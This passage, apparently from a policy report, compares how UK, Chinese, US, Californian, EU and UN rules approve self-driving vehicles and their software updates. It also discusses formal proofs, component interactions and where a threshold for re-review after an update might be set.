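Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if the government authorises it. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and driverless services need a licensed operator. The government must publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but no crash rate per mile exists for careful and competent drivers. Much of the Act depends on further regulations, and the government has planned for the full system to operate from the second half of 2027, with smaller pilot services before then. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to help prepare for deployment in Britain.

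China has used pilot schemes in which ministries approve vehicles with an ADS and cities permit their use on particular roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative at a UN meeting in January 2026 described a national regulation based on the draft UN rules but more detailed.

China is also stricter about updates. Its industry ministry's 2021 guidance forbids manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions through software downloads without approval. Whether this covers a minor correction depends on how officials interpret "update".

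### Proof, interactions and updates

| Law | Approval before driverless service | Approval again after a software update |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | No, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | No |
| California | Yes, a permit | Only with certain other changes, such as a new area |
| European Union | Yes, type approval | If the update affects what the authority approved |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, once in force | Under the separate rules for software updates |
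| UK | Yes, once the full system operates | Left largely to regulations and conditions of authorisation |
| China | Yes, under pilot schemes | Yes, for automated driving functions |

None of these laws appears to require a formal proof. A developer may use one as evidence or rely entirely on tests and engineering judgement. No developer could yet supply a proof for a complete ADS, but a regulator could demand one for small components such as the gate in the school-bus case.

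The laws contain few requirements specific to interactions. California requires an outline of how the key elements of the system interact, and suggests that the developer describe how it tested new hardware or software once installed in the vehicle. A developer could write in the outline that the planner uses the predictor's output even if no one has tested what happens when the predictor changes. UN Regulation 156 goes further by requiring manufacturers to trace how an updated system and other systems depend on each other.

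The UN has not yet settled how to handle updates either. In May 2026, its working group listed "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A threshold would have to separate updates that need a new review from those that don't. It might use the developer's change impact analysis and require a new review of every claim in the safety case whose evidence the update invalidates. This would be a better guide than the size of the code change, since a small change to a priority can alter how a car behaves around every school bus.
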